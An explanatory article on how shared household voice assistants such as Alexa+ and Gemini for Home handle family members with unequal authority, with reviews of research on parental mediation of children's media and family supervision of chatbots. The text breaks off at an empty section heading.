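# Household AI assistants serving several people with unequal authority

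## What is a shared household assistant, and why is unequal authority a problem for it?

A shared household assistant is a voice-operated AI system that several people in one home use through the same devices, typically a smart speaker or display. Examples include Amazon's Alexa and Google's Gemini for Home. These systems play music, set timers, keep calendars and shopping lists, control lights and heating, answer questions and place orders. Unlike a phone, which usually has one user, a shared speaker takes instructions from anyone within range of its microphone, and those people rarely have equal authority. A parent may spend the family's money and set a child's bedtime, while an eight-year-old may do neither. A babysitter may enforce the bedtime for one evening. If the assistant obeys everyone equally, it gives the child a parent's powers. If it obeys only the person who set it up, it refuses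 instructions from a spouse or grandparent.

Many children use voice assistants. In a May 2025 survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*, 37% of US parents of a child aged 12 or younger said the child used a voice assistant. The share was 12% for children under two, 46% at ages 8 to 10 and 53% at 11 to 12. Many teenagers use chatbots, often without their parents' knowledge. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found in *What parents say about their teen's AI use* that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used them, while only 51% of parents thought their own teenager did.

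*AI and Parenting*, an April 2026 survey of 1,004 US parents by Lurie Children's hospital, found that 81% had used AI for some parenting task and 34% had children who used AI tools, toys or chatbots. Of the families whose children used AI, 58% named voice assistants and 55% said the child used AI unsupervised. Roughly a fifth of all parents surveyed therefore reported a child who uses a voice assistant. This is well below Pew's figure for younger children alone, perhaps because many parents do not think of a smart speaker as AI. The hospital does not explain how it recruited respondents, so Pew's numbers are safer to rely on.

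Household assistants also do more than they used to. Older speakers mostly waited for a command and carried it out. Axios' *AI moves into family life*, published in July 2026, describes a shift towards systems that stay on, keep a record of conversations and act on their own more often. The same month, Gemini for Home became able to follow one conversation for up to 15 minutes, according to Android Authority's *Google Home’s latest update tackles one of voice control’s biggest annoyances* (2026). Amazon has pushed further into transactions with Alexa+, its version of Alexa built on large language models. *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported instant voice checkout for bookings, and by October Alexa+ could book a holiday, according to *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (Wilmot, 2026). Amazon now includes Alexa+ free with every Prime membership,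 according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026). These new abilities make obeying the wrong person more serious, since the result could be a holiday charged to the family card rather than an unwanted song.

### From a spoken request to an action

A smart speaker in a kitchen listens for the acoustic pattern of its wake word before someone says that word and then "order more cat food". By default, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the device sends no audio to the company's servers until it detects that pattern or somebody presses a button. The servers then use more computing power to check for the wake word again, and end the stream if they do not find it. The system still makes mistakes, for instance when someone says "Alex" or a television advertisement includes the wake word.

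Later requests in a conversation may not need a wake word. Amazon turns on a setting called Follow Up Mode when a customer joins Alexa+, and the device then accepts further requests directly after an answer. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may mistake a remark to another person in the room for a request. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* describes a similar setting, Continued Conversation, which keeps the microphone open for a few seconds. In a family kitchen, the next person to speak may well be someone other than the person who started the conversation.

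Speech recognition turns the recording into text. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that transcribes speech and then passes the text to a language model loses information carried by the voice, including the speaker's identity. Some newer models process the sound directly. With other models, a separate component has to compare the voice with stored voice profiles, if the household has made any, and pass on a name.

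*AFA* (Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses the speaker's voice to choose which person's memory to open. It transcribes the recording and also computes a numerical representation of the voice, which it compares with those of known users. It then either picks a match or creates a new user. From that person's memory, it takes a personal profile and the three most relevant past exchanges, and adds them to the text that the language model receives.

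The language model then has to turn the words into an action. According to Amazon's launch description of Alexa+, a routing system picks a suitable model for each request, and the model can string together several API calls. An API is a defined way for one program to trigger a function in another. Alexa+ can thus reserve a restaurant table and text the details to a friend in response to one sentence. If a business offers no API, Alexa+ can use the business's website as a person would. For the cat food, the last step is a purchase call, which by default uses the payment method and delivery address on the account and need not depend on who spoke.

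### Principals, authority and the account

Consider a household with two parents, Ana and Ben, who have equal authority. Their daughter Mia is 15 and their son Leo is 8. A grandmother is visiting for two weeks, and a babysitter comes on Friday evenings. Ana bought the kitchen display, set it up under her own account and added her payment card.

| Person | Request | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
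| Ana | "No videos for the children until their homework is done." | The instruction limits other people, has to outlast the conversation, and depends on a fact the assistant cannot check. |
| Ben | "Put a film on for Leo," an hour later. | Ben may be overruling Ana, or may never have heard about her rule. |
| Mia | A question about contraception, which she wants kept private. | Ana can open the account's history, and Mia has some claim to privacy from her parents. |
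| Leo | "Mum said I can buy the next level of my game." | Only Ana can confirm the permission that Leo reports. |
| Grandmother | "Remind me to take my tablets at nine." | She is an adult managing her own health, but the device has no profile of her voice. |
| Babysitter | "Lock Leo's tablet until lunchtime tomorrow." | Her authority over Leo is real, but it ends when the parents come home. |

All six are *principals*, people whose instructions the assistant should act on. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the term a little more broadly, to cover users whose objectives or resources the assistant should represent. The broader definition is useful for Leo's request because it covers Ana even if she is at work and has said nothing. The money is hers, so the assistant has to take her into account.

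*Authority* is a person's right to have an instruction followed, or to set limits on others, in a given matter. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user in its tests a single authority level from 1 to 10. That suits its scenarios, which involve companies with chief executives and interns, but it fits a family badly because who has more authority in a family depends on the matter. The babysitter outranks Mia on Leo's bedtime, while Mia has the better claim over her own alarm clock, and a single level for each person can't represent both.

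The *account holder* is the person who set up the device and controls its settings. Here that is Ana, only because she was the one who opened the box. Ben is her equal as a parent, but the payment card, the history and most of the controls require her login. A *capability* is one action the assistant can perform, such as playing music or ordering goods. Granting people individual capabilities makes more sense than granting or refusing them the whole device, because Leo can then play music without being able to order goods.

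Yang and colleagues also put the general problem into mathematical form. The assistant should choose the action *a* that maximises

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*),

considering only those actions that an explicit policy permits. *U*ᵢ(*a*) measures how well the action serves person *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the priority that person receives. The policy holds the hard rules: which requests take precedence over which, and who may see what. Both the weights and the policy come from outside the model. A company can take them from its organisation chart and its access lists, but few families have written anything of the kind down.

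The formula also doesn't resolve Ana and Ben's disagreement. Suppose both parents have a weight of 1. Playing the film is worth 1 to Ben and 0 to Ana, and refusing to play it is worth 0 to Ben and 1 to Ana. Both actions then score 1, so something other than authority has to break the tie.

### One microphone, one memory, one payment method

Most assistants nevertheless organise their information and permissions around one primary person, which Chen and colleagues call the "single-user assumption". The reasons are partly commercial, since a shop's customer account has one login and one default card. They are also technical, because the usual format for feeding a conversation to a language model has one label for all human speakers. Ana's and Leo's words therefore look as if they came from the same person unless a developer adds their names.

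Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of what happens when other people become involved with such an assistant, and identified 118 distinct cases of risk. Only six concerned households and families, while 31 concerned organisations. So much of what researchers know about the problem comes from offices, where people have job titles and someone has usually decided who may do what.

When several people share one microphone, ordinary words become ambiguous. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one person sets a ten-minute timer for pasta and another sets a thirty-minute timer for laundry. If someone then asks how long is left on "my timer", the assistant cannot answer without knowing who is asking. Questions about "the nanny" or "my wife's car" raise the same difficulty, as Android Authority remarked about Gemini for Home in May 2026. "Call Mum" should reach Ana when Leo says it and perhaps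 the grandmother when Ana says it.

A shared memory causes more serious problems. Alexa+ saves notes on request, and Amazon warns that these "may be accessible to anyone using your Alexa-enabled devices". Amazon also says that what people tell an Echo speaker informs the shopping experience on the Amazon account, and that purchases there inform Alexa. Mia's question about contraception could in principle affect what Ana sees when she next shops.

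Al-Ratrout and colleagues use the term "persona confusion" for answers that draw on the wrong resident's history, as when a grandmother asks about her medication and gets a reply influenced by her grandson's questions about games. They tested their prototype with different users taking alternate turns. Giving each user a separate memory, and opening the right one for each turn, raised the rate of correct attribution from 35.7% to 61.3%, a large gain that still left nearly four answers in ten without a correct match. The prototype's voice-matching component made no errors on 50 clips from five synthetic voices, but this was an easier test than real relatives talking over household noise would be.

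An assistant that remembers conversations can also reveal one person's secrets to another. Wang and colleagues had one speaker confide something to a model, then had either the same speaker or a different one ask about it. Of the nine speech models they tested, most of the openly available ones decided correctly whether to reveal it about half the time, no better than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model that Google has since replaced, got 76% right in English when the first speaker had asked for confidentiality, but 66% when it had to infer from the content alone that the matter was private.

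Wang and colleagues reject separate memories for each person as a remedy, because every potential speaker would have to register and people would lose access to information they want to share. Their objection is reasonable for memory, since Ana and Ben want one shopping list between them, and a household is unlikely to enrol a grandmother's voice for a two-week visit unless prompted. The argument is much weaker for payments, because a wrong charge is worse than making an unfamiliar speaker wait for approval.

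The defaults are also loosest for payments. Amazon enables voice purchasing by default and charges the account's default payment method. The account holder can restrict orders to recognised voices, but according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, that restriction doesn't cover digital purchases, which a child is quite likely to want. Google similarly cautions that on a shared device, anyone who speaks the right command may be able to use one person's linked music and video services.

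### Who is speaking, what they may ask for, and whose word prevails

Discussions of these failures tend to treat three questions as one, though they need different kinds of answer. The first is who is speaking, a fact the assistant can only estimate from a voice or other evidence. The second is what that person may ask for, which somebody in the household has to decide. The third is whose request prevails, which arises only when two people have each asked for something they are entitled to ask for and the assistant cannot do both.

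Leo's game shows why recognition alone is not enough. The display may identify his voice with complete confidence and still have no information about whether Ana agreed to the purchase. The device does not recognize the grandmother, but a request for a reminder to take tablets is harmless from almost anyone, so it can set the reminder without identifying her, though delivering it discreetly is harder. With Ben's film, the assistant may identify him correctly and have a record that he is allowed to choose what Leo watches, but it lacks a precedence rule, which would determine whether his request displaces the one Ana made an hour earlier.

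Products use the same voice profile for convenience and control. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists personal calendars, news, music and reminders among the uses of voice recognition, along with a limit on who can shop. Google lets the people who manage a household restrict spoken searches of home camera footage to users whose voices the system recognises. If Ana enrols the grandmother so that her reminders work properly, that restriction no longer stops the grandmother from searching the footage, because the system treats identifying her as giving her permission.

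The separation has limits because most permissions depend on an estimate of identity. If the display misidentifies Mia's voice as Ana's, which is plausible for a teenage daughter and her mother, Mia will be able to use her mother's card even if the rule about what parents may do is carefully written.

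## What has research on children's media found about parental supervision?

Researchers have studied how adults supervise children's media since at least the 1960s, when the shared device in the home was a television. They call this *parental mediation*, meaning what parents do to manage, interpret or share their children's use of media. The research is relevant to household assistants because it examines whether children fare better when an adult sets limits, explains what is on the screen or watches with them. The differences are small, and it is often unclear whether the parents caused them.

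### From television to the internet

The usual categories come from a questionnaire that Patti Valkenburg and three colleagues published in 1999, in which parents rate how often they do certain things, from "never" to "often". *Meeting preschool screen time recommendations*, which reused the questionnaire with parents of three-year-olds, lists the items. Those for restrictive mediation include setting viewing hours and forbidding certain programmes. Those for instructive mediation, which most researchers now call active mediation, include explaining what something on television really means and pointing out why some things that actors do are bad. The co-viewing items cover watching together because parent and child both like a programme, and laughing about it together, with no mention of explanation.

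Much of the early work dealt with violent television. Amy Nathanson found in a 1999 survey that children had weaker aggressive tendencies if their parents restricted viewing or talked about it. But in 2001 she reported a "forbidden fruit" effect, in which young people, especially teenagers, sought out what their parents had restricted. *A matter of style?* (Fikkers, Piotrowski and Valkenburg, 2017) also describes a 2004 experiment in which Nathanson gave active mediation to some children and not to others, and found no reduction in aggressive behaviour.

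The internet made it harder for parents to share what their children were doing, because a laptop or phone, unlike a television, suits one person, who may be in another room. In 2008 Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper extended the categories to the internet and added monitoring. Parents could also use filters and other technical limits to enforce rules when no adult was present. In 2011 Lynn Schofield Clark added participatory learning, in which parents and children explore digital media together. *Children's Privacy Reasoning About Deceptive Patterns in Mobile Apps* (Chen, Gumusel and colleagues, 2026) separates supervision while the child is online from monitoring afterwards.

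| Type | What the parent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive mediation | Sets rules or technical limits on time, content or functions | Ana allows Leo an hour of television a day and no horror films. She sets his tablet to lock at eight. |
| Active mediation | Talks with the child about media, including explaining and discussing content | Ben tells Leo that the advertisement makes the toy look bigger than it is. |
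| Co-use | Uses media together with the child, with or without discussion | Ana and Mia watch a detective series. |
| Supervision | Stays nearby and keeps an eye on the child | Ben cooks while Leo plays a game at the kitchen table. |
| Monitoring | Checks afterwards what the child did | Ana reads the browsing history on the family laptop. |
| Participatory learning | Learns about the medium alongside the child | Ben and Mia work out how to edit a video. |

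The evidence that these labels describe separate things is weak. *Are Confident Parents Really Aware of Children's Online Risks?* cites a review of ten mediation questionnaires that found no consistent support for two types, three types or any other division. Parents who do one of these things also tend to do the others. *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries* (Wang, 2026) found a correlation of .40 between restriction and "enabling" mediation (talking about online content and encouraging safe exploration). Both also correlated with monitoring, at about .5 each. A benefit that a study attributes to rules may therefore come from the conversations that accompanied them.

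### What the pooled studies found

*Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?* (Collier, Coyne and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 57 studies covering four outcomes: media use, aggression, substance use and sexual behaviour. It reported correlation coefficients (*r*), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Restriction correlated with slightly lower levels of these outcomes (*r* = −.06) and co-viewing with slightly higher levels (*r* = .09). Active mediation had no significant relationship with the outcomes overall, but when they were analysed separately, it correlated with less aggression (*r* = −.08), less sexual behaviour (*r* = −.06) and less substance use (*r* = −.11).

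Media use is not on that last list, which suggests that talking to children does little to reduce the time they spend on media. The figure for co-viewing may be positive partly because watching together is itself media use.

Chen and Shi (2019), in *Reducing Harm From Media*, reached a compatible result from 52 studies with 74,159 participants. Restriction reduced the time children spent on media more than active mediation did. Active mediation and co-use were better than restriction at reducing risks, which according to Wang included cyberbullying and exposure to sexual content. Which type works best therefore depends on what a parent wants, such as less screen time or a child who can cope with a cruel message.

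The pattern changes again for problematic media use, such as gaming disorder. *Is parental mediation negatively associated with problematic media use* (Fam, Männikkö and colleagues, 2022) combined 41 studies with 47,264 children and young people aged 5 to 22. Restriction, which has the clearest link with screen time, had no significant relationship with problematic use, but active mediation and co-use did. The relationships were more complicated within subgroups of studies.

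Wang quotes a 2025 meta-analysis of 88 studies by Tan and colleagues as concluding that there is "no one-size-fits-all approach" to digital parenting. The meta-analysis found that supportive mediation had the strongest link with positive digital wellbeing, while co-use protected best against negative outcomes.

A recent study of YouTube fits the older pattern. Tubefilter's *Is there a right way to moderate children's screen time?* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of California, Davis followed 289 South Korean families for two years. Restriction and co-viewing reduced children's screen time, while the effect of active mediation was not statistically significant. All three increased how much educational content children watched. Even so, children who watched a lot of YouTube at the start generally still did a year later.

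### How small these effects are

If half of a large group of children had parents who restrict media, and half of all the children got into fights, a correlation of −.06 between restriction and fighting would mean that 47% of the restricted children fought, against 53% of the others. With *r* = −.11, which Collier and colleagues report for active mediation and substance use, the split would be 44.5% against 55.5%. The square of the correlation is the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 0.4% in the first case and 1.2% in the second.

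A gap of six percentage points would matter to a health ministry if parents' rules caused it. Ana could not detect it, because she has only two children to observe and cannot see how they would have turned out under other rules. The gap also does not justify designing an assistant on the assumption that stricter settings will make a noticeable difference to a particular child.

Other features of family life have larger correlations than supervision does. *Parental risk factors and moderators of prolonged digital use* pooled 52 studies and found a correlation of .24 between parents' own device use and prolonged use by their preschool children. Wang also cites a study of 16 European countries in which family environment and socioeconomic status accounted for 43% of the variation in children's life satisfaction, while enabling mediation accounted for 1%.

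Part of the reason may be that media use itself has fairly weak links with harm. According to HealthDay's *Digital media tied to risks for child adolescent mental health and development* (2026), a review of 153 studies found correlations of only .09 to .21 between social media use and problems such as depression and substance use. If supervision works by changing what children watch or do online, it can hardly have a stronger effect than the media it controls. Measurement error also tends to shrink correlations, and most of these studies rely on reports from parents or children, which often disagree.

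### Does the parent change the child, or the child the parent?

Most of the studies measured parents and children only once, so they cannot show whether the parents' rules or the children's habits came first. Parents have no reason to forbid violent games to a child who isn't interested in them, a point that Fikkers and colleagues credit to Clark. If Ana starts limiting Leo's games because he plays too much, a survey that month would record both strict rules and heavy play, and the rules would look useless even if they were starting to work.

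The error can also go the other way. Wang suggests that parents of thrill-seeking teenagers may stop supervising them after finding that supervision doesn't help. Lax supervision would then be associated with trouble it did not cause.

Studies that follow families over time give better evidence of cause, but their results so far are mixed. Fikkers and colleagues surveyed 1,029 Dutch adolescents aged 10 to 14 twice, a year apart. Several kinds of parental restriction correlated with exposure to violent media in the first survey, but none predicted a change in exposure over the year. The researchers suggest that a year may be too long an interval, because parents and young adolescents renegotiate their rules every few months. TranSpread's *Parents' screen habits shape teen gaming* (2026) summarises a study of 7,407 adolescents in which parental monitoring and time limits were associated with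 less video gaming one to two years later. The delay makes reverse causation less likely, but some other trait of the family, such as a generally orderly home, could still produce both the rules and the moderate gaming.

Experiments, which can settle the direction of cause, offer limited support for active mediation. Fikkers and colleagues list several in which an adult's comments on violent content reduced aggression only in some children. The effect appeared only in boys in two experiments, and in ten-year-olds but not five-year-olds in another. In a 1968 experiment, the comments worked only if the adult who had made them was present when the researchers observed the children. This suggests that the children were complying with the adult rather than adopting the adult's view.

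### Watching together, with and without talk

Co-viewing can strengthen the effect of whatever is on the screen. Piotrowski (2017), in *The Parental Media Mediation Context of Young Children's Media Use*, explains this with Valkenburg and Peter's "context-convergence hypothesis", which holds that content influences people more when it agrees with the values of those around them, and usually less when it conflicts. If a father watches a brutal film with his son and says nothing, the boy may take the silence for approval.

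Piotrowski describes a study of teenagers that fits the hypothesis, although it concerned peers, not parents. Exposure to media violence predicted more aggression among teenagers who thought their peers were aggressive, and less among those who thought their peers were peaceful. In the first group, the link ran through the belief that peers approved of aggression.

Watching with an adult may also affect children partly by increasing their attention. *Does adult-child co-use during digital media use improve children's learning* (Taylor, Sala and colleagues, 2024) reviews research which found that infants of 12 to 18 months look at and respond to television more when a parent watches with them. In another study it cites, three- and four-year-olds watched a video with an adult for longer than they watched a different video alone. The extra attention is more useful when a programme teaches counting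 than when it shows people hitting each other.

Taylor and colleagues pooled 17 experimental studies in which children aged up to six used digital media with or without an adult. The adults usually talked about the content, so the result does not apply to adults who sit with a child in silence. After removing outliers, they found that children learned slightly more with an adult (*g* = 0.198, 95% CI 0.059 to 0.337), where *g* is the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations. They put the true effect at about 0.15 after allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results. At that size, an average child who used media with an adult would score higher than about 56% of the children who used it alone.

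These experiments can show cause better than surveys can, but they have weaknesses. Sixteen of the 17 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. In eight, the adult was a researcher following a script, who may act very differently from a parent at home. Thirteen used recorded video. Children also seemed to gain only on tests that researchers had devised (*g* = 0.347) and not on standardised tests (*g* = −0.088), although this difference was no longer statistically significant without the outliers.

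### Explained, controlling and inconsistent rules

Parents can set the same limit in very different ways, and Fikkers and colleagues tried to measure the difference. They drew on self-determination theory, a theory of motivation in which people are more likely to adopt a rule as their own if they understand the reason for it and feel that someone has considered their view. Restriction is *autonomy-supportive* when parents explain the reason for it and consider the child's view, *controlling* when they use pressure such as anger, guilt or punishment, and *inconsistent* when they sometimes give in.

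The researchers asked adolescents how their parents would handle a ban on violent programmes. They then compared the answers with how many hours the adolescents spent on violent television and games, and with how often the adolescents hit, threatened or swore at others.

| Style of restriction | Typical statement the adolescent rated | Correlation with violent media | Correlation with aggression |
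|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy-supportive | My parents would explain why I shouldn't watch. | −.32 | −.17 |
| Controlling | My parents would be angry if I still wanted to watch. | .00 | .15 |
| Inconsistent | My parents would say no, but I could watch after a while. | .26 | .22 |

Most of these correlations are several times larger than the pooled figures for restriction in general, so averaging over all kinds of restriction may hide real differences between them. They also point to a problem for households where two adults share the controls. When Ana sets a homework rule and Ben then allows a film, the rule is inconsistent from Leo's point of view, even though each parent has been clear.

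In a study of 1,415 families in Shanghai, summarised by Wang, problematic media use was least likely among three- to six-year-olds whose parents guided their media use a great deal and coordinated how they did it.

But the Dutch evidence for explaining rules is weaker than it looks in the table. Every figure comes from the adolescents themselves, and how well a teenager gets on with her parents may affect whether she remembers an explanation or an argument. Over the following year, only controlling restriction correlated significantly with a change in aggression, and, contrary to the theory, the change was a very small decrease (*r* = −.07).

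Explanations may also prepare children for situations that no rule covers. Chen, Gumusel and colleagues gave nine children aged 8 to 12 a mock social media app with manipulative features, such as a hidden "decline" button and a profile that was public by default. Children whose parents had explained how apps request and use data often reasoned about these features, while those who had mainly learned rules about what to avoid tended to miss the preselected options. The idea is promising but not established, because the study included only nine families and some didn't fit the pattern.

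### How the effects change with age

Parents supervise less as children grow up. Wang analysed surveys of 9,881 young people in six European countries, most of them in early or middle adolescence, and sorted them by how much restriction and enabling mediation they reported. The "disengaged" group, whose parents did little of either, grew from 35.5% to 53.6% in two years. Only about 2% of disengaged cases moved straight to the most active group from one year to the next. Only 42% of the first year's participants were still answering in the third, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

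Some parental withdrawal is appropriate as children get older. Fikkers and colleagues note that adolescents increasingly regard media as a personal matter in which parents have no legitimate say. A restriction that an eight-year-old accepts may provoke a fifteen-year-old to get round it. Complete withdrawal looks worse. In Wang's data, adolescents with disengaged parents reported somewhat worse wellbeing than those with moderately or very active parents, and the latter two groups differed little. This suggests that some involvement is better than none and that more adds little, although happier teenagers may simply be more likely to report involved parents.

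The pooled evidence on age is inconsistent. Chen and Shi found that the effects of active and restrictive mediation varied with age, and according to Wang, they weakened as children entered adolescence. But *Meta-Analysis of the Associations between Digital Parenting and Children’s Positive Digital Well-being*, a 2026 conference paper covering 88 studies, found no difference by age. The results may differ because Chen and Shi studied screen time and risks, while the conference paper is about positive wellbeing. Parents may lose the ability to limit a teenager's screen time long before talking with the teenager stops being useful.

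### From a television to a device that answers back

The findings on explaining rules and applying them consistently are the most likely to apply to a household assistant, because parents can do both whatever the device. The findings on time limits apply less well. Leo might use a speaker for four minutes a day and spend fifty pounds in one of those minutes. Restricting a voice assistant is more about which capabilities a child may use than how long the child uses them.

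Parents also can't check an assistant's answers in advance. Ana can watch a film or read a review of it before Leo sees it, but an assistant composes its answer when he asks, so she can only supervise the conversation as it happens or read the history later. There was no such history for television, and little of the older research can help her decide how much of Mia's history to read.

The largest difference is that an assistant responds to the child. Taylor and colleagues explain that young children generally learn less from a video than from a person, partly because a video cannot react to them. Mathers, Kolancali and colleagues, in *Features of digital media which influence social interactions between adults and children*, describe an experiment that separated an adult's help from the medium's. Preschool children read an electronic book with or without a built-in dictionary, and with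 or without their mother. Those who had both learned the most words, followed by those who read alone with the dictionary, and then those who read with their mother but had no dictionary.

A responsive device may therefore provide some of the help that a co-using adult gives, but it may also displace the adult. If Leo asks the speaker what a frightening word in the news means, Ben may never learn that Leo wondered about it, and will miss the chance to talk to him. Television research cannot show whether the child is better or worse off as a result, because televisions could not answer questions. It also cannot show how children react when a machine rather than a parent forbids something, since the adolescents in the Dutch study were rating their parents' explanations and anger.

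Device design can encourage parents to talk with their children. Mathers and colleagues pooled 15 experiments with 627 pairs of parents and children aged 2 to 7, and found that design features had a moderate effect on how the pairs interacted (*g* = 0.56). Conversation prompts in electronic books, such as questions about the story, had larger effects, between 0.84 and 0.99. Similar prompts in a creative app for parents and children to use together had no effect. It is less certain that the children benefited from the extra talk.

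## How do families supervise shared AI, and how could the assistant help?

Researchers began studying AI in family homes when smart speakers arrived. Families share these devices, but the ones in the early studies could do far less than today's assistants. More recent studies look at more capable chatbots such as ChatGPT, which families mostly use by typing, usually on a phone or laptop. Advice about a shared voice assistant has to draw on both sets of studies.

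### Early studies of smart speakers

Beneteau, Boone and colleagues (2020), in *Parenting with Alexa*, placed a smart speaker in the homes of ten families with children for four weeks. They interviewed each family before and after, and recorded parents and children using the speaker. The speaker sometimes caused conflict, but parents also used it to further their parenting goals. The researchers attribute the speaker's influence to its voice interface, which gave the whole family access.

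Some parents used the speaker to back up a rule. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Parenting with Alexa While the Family is at Home*, which offers advice from the same study, reports that parents set timers so that children would take turns with a toy. One child used the random number generator to help decide when an activity would start. Some participants felt that children listened to Alexa more than to their relatives, though the researchers did not know whether this would last once the novelty wore off. The parent still decides that the children must share, but a timer probably helps because it goes off at the same moment whoever is holding the toy, so neither child can complain of favouritism.

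Children also competed for the device. A parent quoted in the Ponemon Sullivan Report's *Is Alexa getting between you and your partner* described young children who fought over talking to Alexa, cancelled each other's songs and used it to insult one another. The Digital Wellness Lab (2024) also mentions family members competing over music.

Because people speak their requests aloud, children hear what adults ask for and how they ask. KUOW's *Parenting in the age of Alexa*, a radio report from the early years of smart speakers, describes a toddler whose first sentence was a question to the family's Echo Dot about his toy pony. It began with an attempt at the wake word, which he had presumably picked up by listening. An eight-year-old can also learn by listening which words place an order. Children's manner with a voice assistant could also carry over into conversations with their parents,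 according to a 2021 study by Alexis Hiniker and colleagues cited in *Chatbots as social companions* (2023).

*He Is Just Like Me* (Garg and Sengupta, 2020), based on interviews with 18 families and analysis of their Google Home histories, found that children were more likely than adults to regard the assistant as a family member, and that they thought it could think and feel. A child who believes this may think the assistant itself decided to refuse a request when it is applying a parent's setting. *A New Family Member or Just Another Digital Interface*, which covers 20 families with a child aged eight or younger, found that people used smart speakers both to reinforce and to subvert existing power relations at home.

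### How families supervise chatbots

For *Exploring Families' Use and Mediation of Generative AI*, Zhang, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 US families in early 2024. Each had a child aged 8 to 16 who shared a ChatGPT account with a parent. They sorted what parents did into restriction, instruction (their term for active mediation), co-use and supervision, which included reading a child's exchanges afterwards.

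Nine of the families used ChatGPT together at least occasionally, and in four of these the child used it only with a parent. Six restricted access, for example by making the child ask first. Only three reported conversations about AI or about rules for using it.

The families used ChatGPT together in different ways. One parent and son, who live on their own, used it as the third player in card games that need three. In another family, a parent and daughter who disagreed about how to solve a maths problem asked ChatGPT to explain the steps. Parents also supervised their children's use differently. One checked questions before the children sent them. Another preferred to let the child explore alone and read the exchanges later, while a third set no limits because the boy would eventually have to manage without supervision.

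None of the parents had set up a technical limit specifically for ChatGPT, although some had filters on their devices or router. Zhang and colleagues suggest that parents may not have known what limits to set or how to set them. Companies have added controls since then, but a parent still has to find them and understand what they do.

*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different picture of co-use. The researchers collected 1,628 Reddit posts from January 2023 to July 2026 about young people's use of AI for companionship, role play or emotional support, 1,489 from forums for teenagers and 139 from forums for parents. A language model classified the posts, and the researchers compared a sample of its classifications with their own.

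| What parents described | Share of the 139 parenting posts |
|---|---|
| Restriction, such as deleting an app or allowing 15 minutes a day | 39% |
| Supervision, such as reading chat logs | 37% |
| Instruction, such as discussing risks | 32% |
| Co-use | 3% |

The 3% is only four posts, and the accounts of co-use involved young children. Differences between the studies help explain why co-use was more common in the interviews. Zhang and colleagues recruited families who already shared an account, which favours co-use, whereas parents often post on Reddit after discovering something alarming. A parent is also more likely to join a card game than a teenager's romantic role play.

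The Reddit comparison suggests that parents may miss teenagers' use of AI for emotional support. Teenagers mentioned emotional support as a benefit in 27% of posts, and parents in 5%. Parents raised sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk in 47% of posts, and teenagers in 6%. Berkane and colleagues attribute the gap to what parents can observe. Parents can notice long sessions at night without reading the conversation, and sexual messages stand out when they read the log, but they could easily miss a conversation about a quarrel with a friend.

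Their explanation is plausible, but some of the gap could come from the sample. Parents may be more likely to ask strangers for help with sexual messages than with a comforting chat. The parenting posts also covered children of any age, so the two groups were not always describing the same kind of user.

Parents can overhear some of what their children ask a kitchen assistant without opening a log. Ben may hear Leo's questions while cooking, and can join in. But Mia also knows she can be overheard, so she will probably use her phone to ask about a quarrel with a friend. The speaker's history would then give her parents a misleading impression of what she uses AI for.

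### What parents want changed and reported

Parents often don't know what their children ask chatbots, so it is hard to ask them in the abstract what a chatbot should do. For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore showed parents examples. They used a small OpenAI model to generate exchanges between imaginary children and a chatbot, and reduced these to 66 distinct ones. Four parents then rated how realistic and how worrying each exchange was. The researchers kept 12 that seemed realistic but drew different levels of concern from the four parents.

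Another 24 parents, with children aged 6 to 18, reviewed as many of the 12 as they could in 45 minutes. They explained what worried them, how they would change the answer and what they would want to know about.

| Change to the answer | Parents who wanted it, out of 24 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the child's understanding | 19 | Explain that people lock doors for a reason |
| Investigate and empathise | 17 | Ask a child who wants perfect marks what they are struggling with |
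| Refer the child to human support | 16 | Suggest talking to a parent or another trusted adult |
| Refuse, or remove part of the answer | 14 | Leave out a way round the school's internet filter |
| Match the child's age | 9 | Replace "asphyxiation" with a simpler word |

Twenty parents worried about what a child's question might reveal, even if the chatbot answered it well. If a child asks how to start a fire in a bedroom without getting caught, a parent would still worry even if the chatbot firmly refused to help. This helps explain why parents wanted reports on conversations. Twenty parents wanted an alert when a conversation raised a concern, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often.

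Each parent tended to want the same kind of report across scenarios, but the changes they wanted to the answers varied by scenario. A household could therefore choose a reporting setting once for each child and revise it as the child grows up. A single strictness setting for answers would fit less well, because the same parent may want the assistant to refuse one question and answer another with a careful explanation.

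These numbers come from reactions to borderline cases chosen to divide opinion, so they do not measure how often parents would want to intervene in ordinary use. Driscoll and colleagues did not interview children. They also did not build the controls that parents described, so it is unknown whether parents who liked the idea of alerts would still want them after receiving several during a meeting.

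Alerts may also miss important patterns that develop over time. Berkane and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which parents treated single events, such as a mention of suicide or flirtation, as high risk, while experts looked for patterns over time. An alert triggered by certain words would catch a single event but miss that a child has started asking the assistant for comfort every evening. On a shared device, an alert also needs to reach the right person. If it automatically goes to the account holder, Ana will get the alert about Leo's question while she is at work and Ben is standing next to Leo.

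### One assistant or several

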